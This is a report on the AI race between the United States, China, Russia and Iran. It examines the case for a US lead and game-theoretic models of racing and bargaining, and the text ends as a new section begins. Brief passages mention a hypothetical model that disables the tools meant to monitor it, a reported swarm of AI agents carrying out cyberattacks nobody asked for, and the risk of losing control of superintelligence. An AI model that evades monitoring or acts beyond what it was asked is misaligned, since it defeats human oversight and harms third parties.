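# The AI race between the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and the case for a US lead

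## The case for a US lead, and the terms it uses

The AI race is the competition among states, and among the companies under their laws, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in the economy, government and war. The phrase usually refers to the competition between the United States and China. Many American officials, executives and analysts believe the world is safer if the United States stays ahead, and that belief now shapes chip exports, domestic regulation and talks between the two countries.

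Only the United States and China compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes China as the only other country with well-resourced labs trying to build them. Russia and Iran have no frontier developer, but they still matter to the race. Both can run models that others publish and buy systems that China sells, and both have hackers and armed forces that can do damage with AI well short of the best. The United States has a much longer lead over Russia and Iran than over China, so any effect that a lead has by itself should appear first with those two countries.

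In this report, a lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Most proposals for keeping a lead focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and run them for customers. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, and American firms design the best ones. The US government tries to keep these from China with export controls, which are limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad. Anthropic points out that US law covers the sale of a chip but not remote use of it, so a Chinese company can train its models on banned chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not done the same by May.

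A developer short of chips can also keep up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This costs far less than working out independently how to make a model that good. Open-weight models are another way to keep up, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and can also remove their safeguards. These models are probably the most direct way for progress in California or Hangzhou to reach Moscow and Tehran.

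### Five claims in a chain

People often put the case for a US lead as one proposition. It contains at least five:

1. The United States has a lead and can keep it.
2. The lead gives leverage: better terms in bargaining, because the other side needs what one has or fears what one can do.
3. The lead buys time for safety, since a developer with no rival close behind can afford to test a model for longer or hold it back.
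4. The leader shapes the rules and norms that other countries end up living with.
5. A democratic leader will use these advantages better than an authoritarian one.

A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the next. For example, a lead might give no leverage if the country behind expects to catch up within the year and sees no reason to make concessions for technology it will soon have.

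Leverage and time for safety also compete, though advocates tend to count the same months toward both. Spending a lead means using time gained over rivals for safety work, testing or delay instead of going further ahead. A country that spends eight months of a ten-month lead has two left when it negotiates, unless something else, such as export controls, has slowed its rival in the meantime.

The claim about democracies differs from the rest because it concerns how particular companies and officials behave once they are ahead, which chip counts and model scores cannot settle. It also barely addresses the difference between a democratic government and a private company headquartered in a democracy.

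### Useful, necessary, sufficient

A lead is useful for safety if it lowers the risk of catastrophe. It is necessary if the risk can't be brought down to an acceptable level without it. It is sufficient if it would keep the risk acceptably low whatever else anyone does.

Suppose an American company finds in testing that its new model disables the tools meant to monitor it, and that a fix will take six months. The best Chinese model is a year behind. Because of that lead, the company can hold its model back, repair it, and still be ahead.

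Now suppose the two countries are level, but their governments have agreed to hold back any model with this fault and can check on each other. The company still gets its six months, so the lead was not necessary. If the company is instead a year ahead of China again, but only three weeks ahead of an American competitor, it releases the faulty model on schedule, so the lead was not sufficient either.

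These claims need different evidence. A lead is not necessary for safety if there is a workable route to safety without it, and it is not sufficient if a catastrophe is still plausible even when one country leads. Whether a lead is useful is harder to test, because that requires comparing how things go with and without it, including how pursuing it affects the other side.

Writers switch between the three. In *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the economist Sebastien Laye calls American leadership the "sine qua non" for averting the dangers of AI, which is a claim of necessity. Laye also reports that Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, believes "only" a clear US lead will "ensure" a safe future. That wording claims both necessity and sufficiency, but it is Laye's, and Drexel might not endorse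 it. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency outright, but writers tend to imply it with verbs like "ensure".

### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would follow soon after. Whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined. He argued that the United States would have no room for caution if a rival were two months behind, but that a two-year lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. He wanted the labs to be secured against spies to preserve that lead.

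Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion through an argument about chips. In October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure an advantage in AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. They urged the incoming administration to combine faster development at home with strong export controls. Within weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at low cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

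Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that controls were needed to stop China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", as 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reported. In the same essay, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, he wrote that chips would decide whether the world was "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, or one where only the United States and its allies had it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate in December, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

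### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, is the most developed recent statement of the case. Anthropic estimated that China's best models were only several months behind those of the United States, even though China has far less compute. It attributes this to Chinese talent, to labs' access to American chips through smuggling and data centres abroad, and to their distillation of American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company argues that if both the chip access and the distillation were stopped, the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

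Anthropic argues that the US lead would last because an advantage in compute grows over time. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more of the algorithmic improvements that get more out of each chip. As models do more of the research, the lab with the best model also gets the best help in building the next one. On this account, Chinese ingenuity cannot substitute for chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

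In the first scenario, Washington has acted. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American lab makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese firms sell to a narrow group of autocracies. Defenders use the best models to harden networks, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression. Allies and scientists are drawn to the United States, which strengthens its lead, and Beijing has reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

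In the second scenario, Washington has not taken firm action. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China adopts them faster across its economy and army. Its hackers have gained deeper access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer markets, offering second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. They can spare older chips for export because they serve customers in China with American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented.

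The contrast depends on more than model quality. Anthropic describes four fronts:

- intelligence, or who builds the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who integrates AI best into companies and the state;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic puts intelligence first but thinks a country with slightly worse models and much faster adoption could still come out ahead. If that is right, a lead in months measures only one of the four fronts. Anthropic also describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line, which is in slight tension with its warning that 2026 may be the one chance to break away.

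It gives three reasons to care who wins. First, authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI could remove that dependence. Second, new capabilities can reach the battlefield within weeks. If a Chinese lab had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model that finds and chains together software vulnerabilities unaided, the Chinese state would have had first use of it. Third, a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and governments would delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

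Anthropic says that prospects for productive talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A few paragraphs earlier, it makes the stronger claim that a lead is a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. Both claims are about negotiation, and Anthropic doesn't write anywhere that a lead would make AI safe.

Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them. They differ almost only in American policy. When China is two years behind and falling further back, it is simply deterred. There is no third scenario in which the two governments negotiate from rough parity, and none in which the leading country loses control of what it has built. The biggest gap concerns time for safety. In the good scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to write rules, but no American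 company holds back a model, and the lead keeps growing. A few American labs share the frontier, and Anthropic does not discuss how competition among them affects their caution.

Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it proposes. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in exporting American AI, and each of these would hurt its competitors or help its sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and advertising a $30 trillion market while it prepared to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. But the company has also given up some business for its position. By Chhabra's account, it stopped serving firms anywhere in the world with majority owners in China or other restricted regions, and was the only frontier developer to go that far. Because of Anthropic's commercial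 interest, its factual premises, especially that controls work and that distillation explains much of China's progress, need support from people who do not sell models, though that interest does not make the argument wrong. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials who call the controls futile because they are trying to influence American policy, but Anthropic is trying to influence it too.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

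Four months later, Amodei (2026) shifted his emphasis in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He came to this view because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies then coordinate on standards and pace, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

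A year or two is also the size of the lead Anthropic asked for in May, so the two documents together imply using up more or less all of it. Amodei proposes to avoid this through coordination, which he says would provide the time without sacrificing the American lead. But much of the time would then come from agreement, and the lead would contribute less than it seemed to in the spring.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, ruled out stopping because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argued that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He conceded that although a leading company can pull others towards better practice, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He was writing about companies, but the point seems to apply to countries too. Anthropic then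 gave up a little of its own lead by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on its competitors, as Puel (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*.

### The administration's version

The Trump administration shares the goal but gives safety a smaller part in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026), who reported the remark in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, took it to mean that this risk outweighs safety and job losses. That is a fair reading of "biggest", but it is the reporter's interpretation. The line does not appear in the Treasury's published text of the speech, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott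 Bessent at The Economic Club*. In that text, Bessent listed AI among several industries in which America "must lead" and warned that a nation that does not help write the rules of the next economy will answer to those that did.

Bessent argues more bluntly than Anthropic that a lead gives the US leverage. He said that evening that China is willing to talk about AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", and he had told an interviewer in May that he doubted there would be talks if China led. On rules and norms, he said in May that the plan was to build in American practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that by September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China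 won.

The case for a US lead now mostly leaves out time for safety. At the end of September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had also agreed with Xi Jinping that month on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead so that the country would have time for caution, whereas Trump treats keeping the lead as a reason to give up some of that caution. The administration still pays some attention to safety, and in November Bessent said he expected the United States and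 China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Even people who agree on the goal disagree on how to reach it. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes Trump's AI Action Plan on what is at stake: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Its recommendations are nearly the reverse of Anthropic's, which centre on chip controls. The paper argues that export controls on general-purpose AI may already have outlived their usefulness, that attempts to slow China will probably backfire, and that the way to win is to regulate lightly at home and sell abroad. The two sides therefore disagree on whether the US lead would shrink if the US sold China the chips, as Anthropic argues, or if it restricted those sales.

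### What critics dispute

The objections strike at different claims in the chain, and some of them contradict each other.

- The word "lead" hides the hard questions of which capabilities, by how much and for how long, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances count too.
- A rival that expects to be overwhelmed may strike first, which is the thought behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
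- The effort to get ahead may speed up everyone, and so use up the time that the lead was supposed to buy.
- Competition among American companies may keep any of them from spending the lead, however far behind China is.
- If AI becomes strong enough to sweep every other kind of power aside, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States will still control it?
- Treating China as the enemy may spoil the cooperation that safety needs, an objection that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, makes while supporting export controls.
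- China may refuse to join a slowdown whose authors also want to deny it chips, and its government has already dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.
- From the other side, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a country which spends its lead on caution gives it away, while AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes a slowdown conditional on matching Chinese restraint.
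- Companies that profit from the race should not be the ones to set its pace, in Karpf's view, even if their fears are sincere.

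## Formal models of racing: how the size of a lead affects caution

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine Aschenbrenner's idea that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. In most of their models, a long enough lead makes the leader more careful. The models differ on how the lead affects the country behind, and this effect can undo much of the leader's caution.

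### Caution as gap divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

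A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by a gap of Δ (delta). Whatever safety the leader chooses, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The laggard's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking is the better choice when

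s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it chooses a higher level, the laggard reduces its own safety level and wins.

At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6 and cuts the chance to 40%. This result expresses Aschenbrenner's intuition in numbers and is the simplest formal support for a lead. But enmity matters as much as the size of the lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.4. If its lead doubles to 0.4 and enmity doubles to 1, its safety level is still 0.4. A government that lengthens its lead by measures the other side takes as hostile could end up no more careful than before. The model can't be used to determine whether chip controls have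 that effect on Beijing.

This formula measures the gap in units of safety rather than months, so a rival could close a gap of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 of its safety. A twelve-month lead is therefore large if a rival would save two months by skipping its tests, but small if it would save a year.

As long as the gap is smaller than the enmity, the leader also uses up its lead by taking precautions until its score is only just above the laggard's, which is still enough to win. In this model, a lead that the leader keeps, as in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, does not improve safety.

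To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and µ. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. With two teams and µ = 1, the average gap is one third, so at an enmity of 1 the average safety level is also one third and the risk of disaster is two thirds. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 0.42. It stays above one third because a leader that already takes every precaution can't use the rest of its lead to become safer.

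With five teams instead of two, at µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 2/3 to 5/6, because the top two of five tend to be closer together. The gap to the second team limits how cautious the leader can be, wherever that team is based. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, which seems wrong for two companies in San Francisco, but letting enmity vary may not reduce the risk much. Suppose an American lab is 0.6 ahead of a Chinese lab, with an enmity of 1, and 0.05 ahead of an American competitor, with an enmity of only 0.25. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 if it faced only the Chinese lab, but the American competitor limits it to 0.2. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a related result from a different model, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its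 resources towards speed.

### Why knowing the gap can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
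| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is cautious if it is strong, because a strong team is probably ahead. A weak team wins only when its rival is also weak, which becomes rarer as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. Publishing the gap therefore does harm when enmity and µ are both high. It can help when enmity is lower and µ is low, because a team that sees it is well ahead can be more cautious.

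In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter called decisiveness. A team with a worse score still has a fair chance of winning when decisiveness is low, but the model gives the same results as that of Armstrong and colleagues when decisiveness is very high. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. In the example charted in the paper, making capabilities public lowers the risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and raises it above that.

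Decisiveness tends to rise as the route to a technology becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining work well, and speed took priority over caution. Anthropic's argument that computing power decides the AI race implies high decisiveness, the condition under which public knowledge of a narrow gap does the most harm.

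A false belief about the size of the gap can be worse than knowing the gap or being unsure of it. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts and the US Air Force's own estimates convinced Washington that it was far behind in long-range missiles. It rushed to build them and learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show that a country that wrongly believes it is behind will take the same risks as one that really is, so its actual lead does not make it more cautious.

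### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

A careful leader is only half of the problem. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when each of two states would choose to pause its work on superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and they set out to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Their model has four variables:

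- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, in units where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which gives the weaker side a better chance.

W plays much the same role as enmity in the older model. C is new and can be far above 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, whereas a state in this model can fear extinction more than defeat.

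Each state either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85). Racing therefore carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. "Pause" is slightly misleading, because a pausing state can still win. It is closer to slow, risk-free development, and it's an open question whether anyone knows how to develop AI that way.

Four situations can result. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. In Trust, each state pauses only if it is sure the other will too. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

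Roussel and colleagues show these situations as regions on charts, but the formulas in their appendix also give exact results for specific cases. The table covers a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Its last two columns show the risk of catastrophe as a percentage.

| Gap | Leader's chance if both act alike | Catastrophe costs 2 | Catastrophe costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
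| 0 | 50% | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 0.2 | 88% | Leader pauses, laggard races (6%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 0.5 | 99% | Leader pauses, laggard races (0.4%) | Both pause (0%) |

When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, a small lead is worse than parity between states that trust each other. Two equal states can both pause, because each prefers an even chance of a safe win to a better chance of a dangerous one. A state that is 0.1 behind has less to lose by racing, because it wins only 27% of the time if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, it wins 62% of the time, so it races, and the leader, expecting this, races too.

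At a gap of 0.2, the leader is confident enough to pause anyway, as Aschenbrenner hoped a country with a lead would. All the remaining danger comes from the laggard, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The leader's caution makes racing more attractive to the laggard, because a pausing leader is easier to catch. The risk almost disappears only when the gap reaches 0.5, where the laggard's chance of winning falls to about 3%.

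The column where catastrophe carries a loss of 5 shows the most favorable result for a lead in any of these models. At parity, a joint pause still requires the two states to trust each other. Once one of them is 0.1 ahead, trust is no longer needed, because the leader pauses whatever the other does and the laggard fears catastrophe enough to pause as well. But this works only because the laggard would rather lose than run a 15% risk of ruin. If Beijing thinks the danger is exaggerated, the result in the other column applies, however worried Washington is.

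There are ways out of Subversion besides lengthening the lead. At a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the laggard will also pause if the winner's advantage is cut from 1 to 0.6 or if the uncertainty doubles. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the two can avoid a race this way depends on the size of the gap between them.

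Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also found that a laggard can be dangerous, using a model where states can wait and learn before they deploy a technology. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and a clear lead is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles on deploying early, and the risk to everyone falls when it catches up. Russia and Iran look too weak to gamble on winning this race, and China looks more like the capable laggard.

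### The suicide region

In all the models described so far, a state that fears disaster enough will hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in December 2025), Tan (2026) concludes instead that making the disaster worse does not deter anyone.

In Tan's model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan defines as AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and each side loses D in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Coming second is worth −(1 − π)D, since the follower gets no prize and faces the same risk of disaster. A state deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The disaster term cancels, so the condition for deploying is πV > I.

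Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster causes a loss of 100. Each state deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5, even though its own expected losses from disaster make deployment worthwhile only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect to be worse off for it. If the loss from disaster is 1,000, the lower figure stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5.

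The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment, with a system just as likely to fail. Waiting can't prevent the disaster, so the disaster gives no reason to wait. Sharing the disaster isn't enough to produce this result, because the disaster is also shared in Roussel and colleagues' model, and there the damage it would do does deter states. Safety improves with time in Tan's model, but neither state can use that time, because neither can ensure that both wait. The assumption is reasonable for the last days of a race between rivals who can't see or trust each other, but not for a race with a year left.

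Tan also considers a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The size of the possible disaster, D, then affects the state's decision again, but a larger D makes it more willing to deploy. If the state puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it gains an extra 10% of D by going first, which is 10 in the example. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state deploys for any prize. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". The last claim in the case for a US lead is that a democratic leader will handle AI more safely than an authoritarian one, and a state that believes this about itself has a reason to hurry. If both sides believe they are the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

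Even here, a lead can help, but only if the leader knows about it. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right without worrying about being overtaken. But as the leader gets close to finishing, a laggard that can see this may deploy whatever it has. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a share of the prize for the loser. In the example above, promising the loser 40% would delay deployment until it made sense for both countries together.

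Fear of disaster does restrain competitors in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while knowledge of safety improves at a steady rate. There is no risk until the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research can handle, and then the risk depends on how far past it the firm has gone. Both firms race forever if the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high enough. The leader then advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

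In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps racing while the leader pauses, but this adds no danger until the follower reaches the frontier, since risk depends only on the most advanced system. The leader has time to pause because the rival must first catch up, whereas in Tan's model the rival could deploy at once, so waiting achieved nothing. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Secrecy can therefore encourage caution in a single contest, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but weaken restraint that has to last for years.

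### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, notes that people who think a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, but disputes that the AI race is one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise of restraint is worthless in that model, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

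*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, the paper's table swaps these last two payoffs, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, since 10 is more than 2, and to race if it expects the other to race, since 1 is more than 0.

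With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will, so even imperfect verification is useful. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state should race even if it were certain the other would hold back. The result therefore depends on whether winning alone is worse than a world in which nobody builds the technology.

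Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own assumptions that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence could overpower any army, losing control of it would be fatal to the country that built it, and speed makes losing control more likely. A rival that expected to be overpowered might attack first. The few people in command of the system could also overthrow the democracy it was meant to protect.

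One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how hard their argument is to act on. Suppose Washington sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US abstains. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones. That expectation looks weaker now that companies pursue superintelligence in the course of selling AI to the public.

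Their argument is about a race to superintelligence, and they say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without one. The two states in their model are identical, so a lead plays no part in the payoffs. The same is true in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). They found that two equal countries speed up when going first is worth more than the risks they perceive, and that cooperation becomes more stable when going first is worth less. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, added risks that accumulate over time and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

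Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two equal states face a trust dilemma, which diplomacy might solve, when the harm from catastrophe is set at 2. If one state is 0.1 ahead, they no longer face a trust dilemma, because the laggard races even if it is certain that the leader will pause. Once two countries have an agreement, though, a lead can help protect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leading and a following country, and finds that the leader has longer to respond because the follower must first erase the lead. But in every variant of the model that allows any time to respond, that time is shorter after two years than at the start.

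### Who holds the lead and who takes the risk

In all these models a disaster hurts everyone, but the models differ in who can cause one. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can. The laggard's AI never arrives, so the leader's caution protects the world completely. In practice, a Chinese lab that is a year behind releases its own model a year later, however the American lab used the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which safety also depends on the loser's precautions. The more it depended on them, the more dangerous the race became, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own care and so both take less. A lead may only postpone the danger unless the leader uses the time to produce safety methods that the follower adopts, or to negotiate limits on what the follower builds.

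The models also assume that a developer knows how risky its own system is. A team can set its safety level at 0.6, and a racing state knows that it faces a 15% risk. But OpenAI did not knowingly accept a particular probability that a swarm of its agents would carry out cyberattacks. If a leader thinks its system is 95% safe and the true figure is 70%, a longer lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to discover the error.

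Most of the models of rival countries treat each state as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention the influence of the American election calendar. The case for a US lead faces a more serious problem because competing companies decide whether to use that lead to proceed more cautiously.

Nearly all of these models also take the lead as given. Armstrong and colleagues assign capabilities at random, and Roussel and colleagues choose a gap and work out what follows. No team has to do anything to get ahead, so the models can't be used to test the objection that trying to get ahead speeds up everyone or makes the rival more hostile. They also can't be used to estimate the enmity in Beijing or how bad Trump and Xi each think losing control would be, although small changes in these values move the two countries from a mutual pause to a race. Finally, the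 models assume that a leader will use its lead to take precautions, which is what advocates of a lead most need to demonstrate. A team with a gap of 0.6 takes 0.6 worth of precautions because that maximises its payoff, but a real company with the same gap can also use it to ship more products.

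## Bargaining theory: when a lead gives leverage and when it invites attack

Most models of racing leave out negotiation, but much of the case for a US lead depends on it. Bessent, for example, has said that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead.

A lead could strengthen a country's bargaining position in three ways. The leader loses less if the talks fail, so it can walk away more easily. It has something to offer, such as chips, access to its best models or a share of the income from them. It can also threaten to withhold these things, or to do harm with cyberattacks and better weapons. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, lists many such rewards and penalties in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The rewards include early access to the commercial products of AI.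 The penalties run from tariffs and visa bans to a full embargo and, in extreme cases, military threats by a coalition. Brundage would tie them to agreed safety standards, so that a country under pressure knows how to get the pressure lifted.

The leverage a lead gives depends first on how badly the rival needs what the leader has. Chinese companies want American chips, but every restriction gives Beijing another reason to make its own. The leader's threats must also be believable, and an embargo is less believable if American chipmakers would lose a large market. The rival must also trust the leader to keep its promises. China would gain little by limiting its own AI in return for access to American models if Washington could cut off that access a year later. The lead has to last long enough for the rival to prefer a deal to waiting. Finally, the rival must have little to withhold in return,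 but China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

### How a lead changes the terms

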